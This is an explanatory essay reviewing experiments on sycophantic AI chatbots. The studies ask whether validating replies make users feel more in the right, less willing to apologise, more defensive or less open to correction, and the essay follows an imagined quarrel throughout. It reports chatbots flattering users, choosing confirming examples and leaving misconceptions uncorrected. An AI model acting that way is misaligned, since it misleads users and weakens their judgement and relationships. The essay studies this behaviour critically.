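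Cheng and colleagues don't establish why people often read "neutral" replies as approval, but some reasons are likely. Ruth asked whether she was wrong, and an answer that discusses busy weeks and clear communication without saying yes sounds like a no. She may also assume that a knowledgeable adviser would have pointed out anything seriously wrong. And because the AI has heard only her side, even a carefully balanced summary will tend to favour her.

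If neutral replies come across as approval, N will be close to A. An experiment that compares approving and neutral AI will then find little difference, even if both make people worse at owning their mistakes than if they hadn't asked. To rule that out, researchers would need another group that doesn't consult an AI. The table shows what each comparison can establish.

| Comparison | What a difference would show | Evidence so far |
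|---|---|---|
| Approving and disapproving AI | How far an AI's verdict can shift people in total | Cheng and colleagues, on feeling right and willingness to repair |
| Approving and neutral AI | What approval adds | Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, on blaming the other person, perspective-taking and humility |
| Neutral and disapproving AI | What criticism adds | The three-week experiment below has similar groups, but its main outcomes are general attitudes |
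| Approving AI and no AI | Whether people would be better off not asking | The same three-week experiment, with the same limitation |
| Neutral AI and no AI | What talking the matter over does by itself | The same again |

The follow-up on warning labels by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because all of its participants talked to an approving AI.

### Approval compared with a neutral AI

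The most relevant evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, who wanted to separate the effect of approval from the effect of not being challenged. Their neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because GPT-4o tends towards approval by default, they had it write an ordinary reply, then removed any validating language in a second step.

In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the approving or the neutral AI. Those who used the approving AI rated it higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54), for validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), and for giving them confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). The two groups gave about equal ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. So even if people take some neutral replies as approval, participants found the neutral AI less approving.

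A separate group of 228 people had said they would want care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but would value practical advice about equally from both. The approving AI thus gave people more of the care and validation they look for in friends, but no more practical advice.

Their preregistered experiment with 1,099 people covered a single conversation and found no increase in blame of the other person and no loss of perspective-taking. The paper reports this result in a footnote, without averages or effect sizes. The researchers ran the experiment to check an explanation for a different result, that people who used the approving AI became less satisfied with their social lives.

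This is a problem for the simplest version of the worry, in which the chatbot tells Ruth she was right and she therefore decides that Omar was at fault. The experiment should easily have detected an effect as large as the one on feeling right in Study 3. With two equal groups of about 550, it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one. For example, if approval accounted for half of Study 3's effect on willingness to repair, the difference would be about 0.13 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

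The results also don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments asked different questions. Ruth could feel more in the right without blaming Omar more if approval persuaded her that forgetting was understandable and nobody was at fault. She could also vividly picture him waiting on the pavement and still decide that a text message was enough of an apology. The obvious next experiment would keep Study 3's questions about rightness and repair and add the neutral AI.

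A longer study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gives one hint about how that experiment might turn out. It also included a challenging AI, which questioned users' views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. People who used the approving AI felt more certain of their own perspective than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. If feelings of being in the right follow the same pattern, much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism. This is only suggestive, though, because certainty about a personal dilemma isn't the same as feeling blameless in a quarrel.

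The evidence that criticism makes people reconsider looks stronger than the evidence that approval makes them more stubborn. If only criticism has an effect, Ruth would be no more stubborn after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a bland one, but she would have missed a conversation that might have changed her mind.

### Talking to other people afterwards

An approving AI might also affect whether people then have that conversation with someone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and to name a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult. Participants discussed the situation with either the approving or the neutral AI, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had talked to the approving AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (d =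 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.27). The effects were slightly larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

These effects are small, and participants only predicted how the conversation would go. But the effects appeared in a comparison with a neutral AI, so criticism can't explain them. That gives some support to the relief explanation, in which a comforted user stops seeking other opinions.

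The longer study began with 1,364 people and lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the approving, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that only filled in surveys at the beginning and end. Those with an AI were meant to have twelve conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from topics where uncritical support could do some harm, because the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone, ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 16% of the people with an AI didn't complete all twelve conversations, with similar rates in each group.

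Three weeks of approval from an AI made no detectable difference to intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong (d = 0.01 compared with the neutral AI). People who lost some of that willingness would presumably admit fault less often. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a substantial change. But a general questionnaire could miss a change that appears only when people think about a particular quarrel, and three weeks is a short time to change someone's character. Myra Cheng told Stanford that she worries "people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations", a loss that could take years.

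Approval didn't significantly raise people's ratings of themselves either, whether they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.09) or with people in their lives (d = 0.14).

People who used the approving AI were less satisfied with their real-life interactions than those who used the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 and 5.70 respectively on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26). They didn't spend significantly less time with others, but their preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group.

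Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the AI came close to making people feel as well understood as their friends did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the approving group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers didn't vary the gap independently, so people who were already growing dissatisfied with their friends may have started to feel that the AI understood them better.

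Two smaller findings from this study deserve more attention. The approving AI's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than the other versions' advice, and people who received it said they were more likely to act on it. Approval could therefore reduce apologies through the advice that comes with it. Ruth might feel as guilty as before but follow a suggestion to give herself some space this weekend instead of ringing Omar. Study 3 was poorly suited to detecting this because Cheng and colleagues had told both of their AIs not to suggest actions unprompted.

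### Which people to compare the AI with

Ruth might otherwise ask a friend, and friends flatter people too. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish that approval has a causal effect but questions the human baseline, which came from sources such as highly rated online comments. Simanaitis (2026) quotes Meng's main objection in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*: "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically."

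Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because users often see AI as a neutral source. They add that their results held up when they used judgements from paid online workers instead of Reddit readers. They say it is still an open question whether close friends would approve more or less often than strangers.

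That is a reasonable defence of the count of how often AI approves. Ruth's manager would be a fair comparison if she goes to the chatbot for an impartial view, and her best friend would be if she goes for comfort. But the letter doesn't undermine the experiments on fault and amends, which compared two AI replies and so needed no human baseline. Those experiments lacked a neutral reply for comparison, a gap that neither side discusses in the passages Simanaitis quotes.

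The reply is less convincing on emotional validation. Cheng and colleagues agree with Meng that researchers should separate its effects from those of perceived authority, and point to Study 2a, where a warm and friendly tone didn't explain the results. But a response can validate someone's feelings in a neutral tone. In both the warm and the neutral version, the approving response to the man at Christmas called his wish to share the news understandable, described him as thoughtful and told him he wasn't in the wrong. Because it approved of his feelings, his character and his act together, we can't tell from Study 2a which of these made people feel more in the right. An AI that sympathised with Ruth while telling her that she should have written the lift down might not have the same effect.

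Study 2b is more relevant to Meng's point about friends. People responded to approval in much the same way when they thought a person had written it, so a friend who tells Ruth that anyone would have forgotten may do as much harm in one conversation as a chatbot that says the same. But the friend may hear Omar's side at work on Monday, and can then ask Ruth whether she ever rang him back.

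## Whether AI approval makes people defend themselves harder

If Ruth's friend asks on Monday why she hasn't rung Omar, she might admit that she has been putting it off, or she might give half a dozen reasons why he should ring her. Giving that many reasons would be a sign of defensive bolstering, which would probably be harder to change than a vague feeling of being in the right.

### Telling bolstering from confidence

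Most experiments on AI advice measure how confident people feel afterwards, which is a poor test of bolstering because people tend to feel surer after almost any conversation with a chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people who discussed policies with an AI became more confident by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ reliably between the flattering versions and the one told to put accuracy first.

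People can also have good reason to feel more certain. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the default chatbot made people more certain of their choices by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. They had apparently learned something, since they moved away from their initial leanings and, on tasks with a right answer, made smaller errors than people who decided alone.

Bolstering should show up in the reasons people give. People who bolster give more reasons for their own side and fewer for the other, and their thinking becomes less complex by the measure Tetlock's coders used. They also take a firmer stand, so new facts change their views less.

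Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that Omar was at least half to blame. In a balanced account, she might say, "I said I'd be there and I wasn't, and he rang me twice. But I'd only offered in passing, and with a job at stake I think he should have checked with me the night before." In a bolstered account, she might say, "He never confirmed. Nobody relies on a casual offer for something that important. He could have got a taxi, and he's so disorganised that he'd probably have been late anyway."

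The balanced account may still be too easy on Ruth, but it weighs facts that count against her. The bolstered account gives more reasons, all in her favor, and ends by complaining about Omar's character. If Ruth then found an unread message in which Omar had confirmed the time, her balanced account would no longer hold and she would have to think again, whereas her bolstered account would lose only one of its reasons. Asking Ruth how confident she is can't distinguish the two accounts, because she would have answered 90% in both cases.

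A one-sided account also doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced it. Ruth had already left out the two calls when the chatbot replied. To attribute the one-sidedness to the chatbot, researchers would have to compare her account with one she wrote before the reply, or with the accounts of people who received a different reply.

### Praise, silence and counterarguments

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, came closest to testing this. They had 31 Korean adults discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o. In one, your best friend has confessed to a hit-and-run that left a child in a wheelchair, and an innocent person is now on trial for it. In another, you see a friend's fiancé checking into a hotel with another woman three months before the wedding. In the third, you can rescue a homeless sibling only by spending the money you saved for your marriage.

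Participants picked one of two options for each dilemma and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then discussed the choice with the AI and answered the same questions again. Everyone met three styles of AI, one per dilemma, in varying order. Two of the styles draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people want approval but also want others not to interfere:

- In active sycophancy, the AI praised the user's choice and pointed out problems with the alternative.
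- In passive sycophancy, it avoided judging and stressed that the decision was the user's own.
- The neutral AI set out the gains and losses of both options.

| Average | Active | Passive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence, in points out of 100 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Openness to being wrong (1–7) | 4.09 | 4.29 | 5.18 |
| How supportive the AI seemed (1–7) | 6.42 | 5.07 | 3.87 |
| How objective the AI seemed (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
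| Words of praise per AI message | 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Contrasts such as "on the other hand" per AI message | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

People changed their choice in only 3.2% of the sessions, or about three out of 93. Ryu and colleagues describe the differences in confidence as significant but give no test result for them, and with so few people a gap of four points could be chance.

The results on open-mindedness are stronger. Participants answered ten questions, which the researchers sorted into three groups, about how they had thought during the conversation. They reported more open-minded thinking with the neutral AI in all three groups. The group shown in the table is the most useful because it includes a question about whether people had considered that they might be wrong, which is close to preemptive self-criticism.

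Answers to some of the other questions depend on the AI as much as on the person. One question is whether participants were "able to learn from challenging questions", and they can't score well on that if the AI doesn't ask any. The gap between the neutral AI and the others was largest in the group that contains this question. Participants answered these questions only after talking to the AI, so we can't tell whether sycophancy made them less open-minded or the neutral AI made them more open-minded.

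That "neutral" AI also challenged people's choices. The researchers told it to provide "cold analysis" and, when necessary, to argue for the option the user had rejected so that the user would reconsider. One participant complained that it "kept opposing". The experiment therefore compares a mild challenge with two ways of leaving people unchallenged, and it can't show that praise made anybody more defensive than they would have been without an AI.

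The passive AI used no more praise than the neutral AI, yet people's confidence rose almost as much as it did with the AI that praised them. They also rated the passive AI as fairly supportive. In the interviews, most people found its refusal to take a view insincere, but some took it as quiet agreement. This supports the suspicion that people read noncommittal replies as approval. If so, deleting "anyone would forget in a week like that" from the chatbot's reply wouldn't help Ruth much unless developers also added something about Omar standing outside his flat.

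### Defending a choice or just ceasing to think about it

Ryu and colleagues conclude from the interviews that people who received active sycophancy concentrated on justifying their first choice. One participant said, "It made me focus only on the one thought I had chosen." That could be bolstering. But another said, "I felt there was no need to talk anymore", which sounds more like losing interest in the question.

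An agreeable chatbot gives Ruth no criticism to prepare for, so she may just feel better and watch television without thinking of any new reasons why Omar was at fault. Omar gets no apology that evening, whether she does this or bolsters. But if she has only stopped thinking about it, she might give way on Friday as soon as he mentions the two calls, while if she has bolstered, she would have an answer for him.

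There is a little evidence that flattery doesn't make people argue more. Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged about as many messages with the most flattering AI (3.28 per discussion) as with the one that put accuracy first (3.57). But message count is a crude measure of effort, since someone can argue at length in one message.

The neutral AI may even have encouraged some bolstering. One person Ryu and colleagues interviewed said that answering its challenges had made their thoughts "more concrete" and made them more confident, and another called their final position more "sophisticated". They may have taken the counterarguments into account, or they may have found a rebuttal to each one and become better at defending their original choice. Almost everybody kept that choice, so either is possible.

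The dilemmas also gave people little to be defensive about. All three were hypothetical and asked what to do next about a problem the participants hadn't caused, such as whether to report a friend's crime. The researchers did ask about responsibility, with statements such as "The final responsibility for this decision lies with me." Changes in these ratings differed only slightly between the three styles, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and 31 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

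### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran much larger experiments that measured how firmly people hold their views. Americans rated their support for a policy and their certainty about it, talked to a chatbot, and rated both again. The first experiment, with 1,083 people, was about gun control. The second, with 1,019, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183, tested whether facts or validation mattered more.

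In the first two experiments, one group talked to a chatbot told to validate their views and another to a chatbot told to question them. A third group talked to an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Comparing the other groups with the control group makes it possible to separate the effect of approval from the effect of criticism, which Cheng and colleagues couldn't do in their experiments on quarrels.

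*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. If both figures are relative to the control group, approval accounts for slightly more than half of the roughly five-point gap between the two chatbots. The validating chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points.

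This is the best evidence that approval by itself can harden a person's position. But the effects are small, and the researchers were surprised that the ordinary GPT-4o chatbot didn't significantly change how extreme people's views were. That result shouldn't reassure Ruth much, because ordinary chatbots often take the user's side in a quarrel.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern on milder subjects such as single-use plastics. People moved further from the middle of the scale in 28.3% of discussions with the default AI, 26.4% with the most flattering version and 19.0% with the version that put accuracy first. Flattery beyond the default therefore made no obvious difference. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version but in only 3.6% of those with the default AI, though this difference is less certain after a correction for the number of tests. The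 study had no group without an AI, so again the clearest contrast is between people whom the AI challenged and people whom it didn't.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who decided without an AI, and their results point the other way. Even people whose chatbot was told to help them feel confident in their leaning didn't move significantly further in that direction than people who decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that even an ordinary agreeable chatbot would push people further the way they were leaning, but it had a moderating effect instead. The more flattering chatbot cancelled that effect. It also raised certainty more than the ordinary one and apparently improved accuracy less, which is closer to what people fear from flattery.

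The subject matter may explain the difference. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were presumably new to tasks such as forecasting a company's earnings, so even a biased adviser could tell them something useful. People usually already have a settled opinion on gun control. Ruth is somewhere in between. She has barely begun to take a position, but she knows far more about what happened on Thursday than the chatbot does. It can't correct her by mentioning the two calls, because she hasn't told it about them.

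In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbots made views more extreme mainly by offering one-sided facts. People may therefore gain reasons for their views that they didn't think of themselves. Ruth's chatbot can't look up facts about Omar, but it can tell her that people usually confirm a lift the night before, and she might repeat that to him on Friday as her own idea.

Treating any of this as evidence about personal mistakes is risky. People often share their views on abortion with their family and friends, and may have defended those views for years. Giving ground would hurt them socially, but they wouldn't have to apologise to anyone. Ruth formed her opinion about Thursday only hours ago, and if she changes it, she owes Omar a phone call to apologise. So she is probably easier to persuade than someone with a settled view on abortion, but has a stronger motive for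 wanting the chatbot to be right.

A more extreme view isn't necessarily less thoughtful. Someone can support a total ban on handguns after considering the other side at length. In a quarrel, the extreme position is sometimes correct, as it would be if Ruth had promised Omar the lift in writing and then gone shopping.

The higher self-ratings that the agreeable chatbots produced seem closer to Ruth's situation. They could make her more defensive, as Aronson's theory predicts, or more willing to admit a lapse, as Steele's predicts. Rathje and colleagues measured these self-ratings after conversations about politics, in which participants had no lapse to admit.

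### What users write afterwards

No published study appears to have scored users' own reasoning after AI approval the way Tetlock's coders scored thoughts about the death penalty. This is the most important gap in the evidence on bolstering. Researchers have recorded how sure people feel, how extreme their views are and how open-minded they say they were, but not whether their reasons became more one-sided.

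Some studies have come close. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices in their tasks and had a model check which ones came up in about 10,000 conversations. They counted only the considerations that the chatbot raised, but the same list would also work on what participants wrote, which was about 80 words per conversation. Ryu and colleagues had people begin each conversation by completing the sentence "My current choice is ___ because ___", but report no score for how complex the reasons were.

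*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) did analyse what users wrote, searching their messages for keywords that suggest agreement, independent thinking or probing questions. But the study was about misinformation, and keywords can't show how well someone connects two sides of an argument. Ruth could write "I'm not sure" and "in my opinion" several times and still blame Omar for everything.

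The letters that Cheng and colleagues collected in the imagined quarrels are the most promising material for testing this. The published figures show how many people apologised or admitted fault, but not how they reasoned. Coders who didn't know which reply each person had read could count the reasons on each side in the letters and score how complex the reasoning is.

The letters would still be an imperfect test, because the instructions invited one-sided answers and no group read a neutral reply. In a better experiment, people would write about a real quarrel before and after talking to an approving, neutral or critical AI, while another group would write without talking to one. Coders would need to mark which reasons came from the AI. The researchers could then show each participant a message from the other person in their quarrel and see who reconsidered.

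## Whether people change a wrong choice after AI advice

Suppose Ruth finds an unread message from Omar confirming the time. She might change her mind about whose fault it was, or reverse her decision not to ring him. She should at least correct her claim that he never confirmed, because the message on her phone shows that it is false.

People can do one of these without the others. Ruth could admit that Omar confirmed and still think he should have taken a taxi. Or she could ring him to avoid conflict at work without changing her mind about anything.

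Researchers can test the effect of AI advice most clearly on questions with a known right answer, such as sums, because everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. If someone feels less to blame after talking to a chatbot, outsiders will disagree about whether her earlier self-blame was fair. But few people are ashamed of getting a sum wrong, so experiments that use such questions leave out much of what makes it hard to own a mistake.

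### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths argue that an agreeable AI can mislead a perfectly rational person without telling her anything false. It only has to pick examples that fit what she already thinks, while she assumes they are a fair sample.

In an example with invented figures, a user is trying to work out which sets of three numbers a hidden rule allows, and she is considering two possible rules. The narrow rule, "even numbers rising by two", allows 10 sets. The broad rule, "any three even numbers", allows 100, including those 10. The broad rule is correct, but she thinks the two are equally likely and happens to guess the narrow one.

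The chatbot gives her a set that fits her guess, 8-10-12. A random draw would produce that set one time in 10 under the narrow rule, but only one time in 100 under the broad rule. She therefore updates her belief in the narrow rule to

(½ × 1/10) ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/100) = 10/11, or about 91%.

Another example of the same kind raises her confidence to 99%. If the chatbot had drawn at random from the sets that the true rule allows, it would have shown her something like 14-2-40 nine times out of ten, and she would have dropped her guess at once.

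In a group of 100 such users, suppose half guess each rule. The 50 who guess the narrow rule all become 91% sure of it. Of the 50 who guess the broad rule, 45 see a set that rules out the narrow rule, while 5 by chance see a set that fits the narrow rule and also become 91% sure of it. The average belief in the narrow rule is 55 × 10/11 ÷ 100, or 50%, the same as at the start. Each person has become surer of one rule, but the group's average belief is no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally, as long as people's guesses reflect how likely they think each rule is.

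The argument depends on the user trusting the sample. If she knew that the chatbot always picks examples to fit her guess, she would learn nothing from 8-10-12.

In a quarrel, many of the examples come from the user's own memory. If Ruth suspects that Omar is disorganised, a chatbot might ask about other times he forgot something. She remembers two and feels more certain, although a fair sample would also include the twenty times he turned up as agreed.

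Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers.

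| How the chatbot picked the next set | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (the ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, though 94% of them were wrong about the rule. The researchers also told one version to praise people's thinking, without telling it how to pick numbers, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise did no obvious harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's choice of numbers as examples seems to have mattered more.

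Even with random examples, seven people in ten failed to find the right answer. They mostly learned only that their guess was wrong. That is still useful in a quarrel, because if Ruth doubts her view, she might ask Omar for his side. But about 16% of the people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The measured drop in confidence therefore leaves out some people who may have given up in frustration.

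Deliberately contradicting people wasn't clearly better than confirming their guesses, because the gap between 14.1% and 8.4% could be due to chance. A chatbot that opposed whatever Ruth said would also choose its evidence based on her opinion.

People had little reason to defend a wrong guess about numbers, so an error can evidently survive an agreeable chatbot without any self-justification.

### Novices with mistaken ideas

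*Invisible Saboteurs*, by Jessica Bo and colleagues, used a more realistic problem. The 24 undergraduates in the study knew only the basics of machine learning and had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a program with four planted faults. They wrote down what they thought was wrong before asking a chatbot for help. Each student worked on one program with an agreeable chatbot and another with a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas.

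Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not reliably better than no improvement. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, but they spent 47% of their working time with the agreeable chatbot acting on bad advice that confirmed those ideas, compared with 3% with the correcting one. One student received irrelevant code that seemed to support a wrong theory, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and then struggled to get the code to run.

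Students also rated twelve statements about each program before and after, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one made no reliable difference. Bo and colleagues write that sycophancy can "reinforce misconceptions", but their figures support a milder claim, that the agreeable chatbot left misconceptions uncorrected. The number of statements students got right didn't differ reliably either, and the correcting chatbot mainly made students more confident in the right answers.

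That chatbot also had help that Ruth's would lack, from another model that had seen the solutions and identified the student's mistaken ideas for it. Even then, correction didn't always work. One student dismissed an accurate warning about the program and later marked the chatbot down as unreliable for giving it.

AI advice sometimes reduces people's errors. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot helped people make smaller errors, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people's judgements about income, reoffending and dating usually became more accurate after they consulted three AIs.

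AI advice can also discourage people from admitting they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less likely to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them overrule the AI more often but didn't restore their willingness to admit not knowing. If Ruth can't tell how much of the blame is hers, "I don't know yet" may be her most accurate answer on Thursday night.

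### Acting on advice about one's own life

Most people say they act on an AI's personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60% of the control group.

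People didn't become more cautious when more was at stake. Even when a model had graded the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of people said they had followed it. Among those with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%.

These figures don't show how often people changed their plans. Someone who was already going to ring her sister may say she followed the chatbot's advice to do so. And since 60% of people who had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, some participants may have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. However, people were more likely to have followed advice that surprised them, which suggests that the advice sometimes did more than confirm an existing plan.

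Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relation between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they looked at the components of sycophancy separately, people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis or varied the flattery themselves. If the link is real, a compliment about Ruth's kindness could make her more likely to follow the advice that comes with it, including advice to let things cool down before she rings Omar.

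AI advice made no detectable difference when researchers measured a decision instead of asking about it later. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some stated an initial preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided alone.

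The AI approved of what people proposed in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. People found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing, yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after deciding alone. These differences could be due to chance. The final amount people gave depended heavily on how much they had first said they would give.

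This is less surprising given what the AI recommended. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated the user's point of view. An adviser that keeps its suggestions close to what people already want will seldom change their decisions, however much they trust it.

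The comparison with people who decided alone isn't quite fair, because they didn't have to state a preference first. None of the participants had a lapse to repair, either.

### Deferring to a verdict or weighing the reasons

Research on ChatGPT's moral advice began with the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed each participant one of six such answers, then asked for the participant's own verdict. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* reports that the 767 people in the analysis leaned towards the answer they had read, even if they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% believed the answer hadn't influenced them.

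Those participants gave no opinion before they read the advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked for judgements before and after the advice. In one of their dilemmas, you have agreed to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 online. People marked what you should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the unselfish option.

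In one experiment, 490 people tried a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems before reading its advice on the dilemma. The researchers had told it to give half of them useless answers. For example, when asked about teammates who don't do their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version far less trustworthy, but its advice on the dilemma changed their judgements about as much as the good version's did. Across all the groups, judgements changed by an average of 18.5 points.

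In another experiment, AdviceAI told all 663 participants to take the selfish option. It gave one group no reasons and just repeated the facts of the dilemma, and they moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. It gave a second group sensible reasons, such as what they could do with the extra money, but these were not reliably more persuasive than no reasons. It gave a third group absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and they moved about 7 points away from the selfish option.

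Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's verdict as long as its reasons don't look obviously wrong. But the sensible reasons may have been redundant, because the version without reasons repeated both prices and anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. Facts did matter in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where the chatbot could tell people things they hadn't known.

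Ruth's situation is more like the laptop dilemma, because everything the chatbot knows about Thursday came from her. Simply telling her "anyone would forget in a week like that" might therefore sway her as much as a well-argued defence, so it is less certain that a persuasive argument is the most harmful thing a chatbot could offer her.

These participants also shifted far more readily than Ryu and colleagues' participants, who changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions. The studies measured change differently, and moving a slider is easier than switching to the opposite choice. The advice also differed. Most people in the laptop experiments started on the unselfish side and many then read selfish advice, whereas two of Ryu and colleagues' three chatbots gave people no reason to reconsider.

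### Advice before and after a choice

Research on accountability suggests that AI advice should have less effect on people who have already chosen. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies of moral advice. People read the advice before deciding in three of the studies and after deciding in the other. The advice swayed people in all four, and it made little difference whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

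In the study that gave advice after people had chosen, 356 participants, many of them students, picked between two options in each of four dilemmas. Two dilemmas were about sacrificing one person to save others, and two were about everyday matters such as helping a neighbour. Participants then read two sentences of advice, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to make the same choice again.

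When the advice opposed their choice, people switched in about 15% of cases (13% for the AI and 17% for the human, not a reliable difference). In the everyday dilemmas, people who had first chosen selfishly switched in 30% of these cases (31 of 105), compared with 11% (20 of 187) for those who had first chosen unselfishly. Wolff suggests that people more readily accept advice that favours what society approves of, but the statistical test of whether opposing advice affected selfish choosers more was inconclusive.

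If that is right, a chatbot that told Ruth to apologise would be more likely to change her mind than one that told her not to bother. But an agreeable chatbot would rarely tell her to apologise unless she already seemed inclined to.

Wolff also argues that people who didn't switch still moved towards the advice, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The argument relies on their final answers on a sliding scale, which differed according to the advice they had read. Participants used the scale only after reading the advice, so there is no earlier rating to compare. And when the advice opposed people's first choices, everyone who read unselfish advice had chosen selfishly, and everyone who read selfish advice had chosen unselfishly, so the difference may reflect those first choices.

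None of the experiments covered here randomly assigned people to receive the same advice either before or after making a choice. Wolff's studies used different dilemmas and measures, so their results can't show whether timing mattered. But Wolff cites a 2022 paper by Rebholz and Hütter as evidence that people give less weight to advice that arrives after a first decision.

Other research suggests people favour advice that matches what they have already decided. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it agreed with their diagnosis. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 27 people whose first answers to puzzles sometimes differed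 from an AI's. The more confident they had been in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, whether or not it was correct.

Timing probably matters, but not necessarily for the reason accountability researchers give. In Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 experiment, taking a stand mattered only if people expected to justify themselves, and nobody in Wolff's study had to. Wolff's participants may have kept their choices because they had already considered the obvious arguments and learned little from the two sentences of advice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary both when the advice arrives and whether people expect to justify their choice.

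If early advice does carry more weight, an agreeable chatbot is riskier early on. It could more easily sway Ruth towards or against ringing Omar before she had decided.

### Sticking with a failing plan

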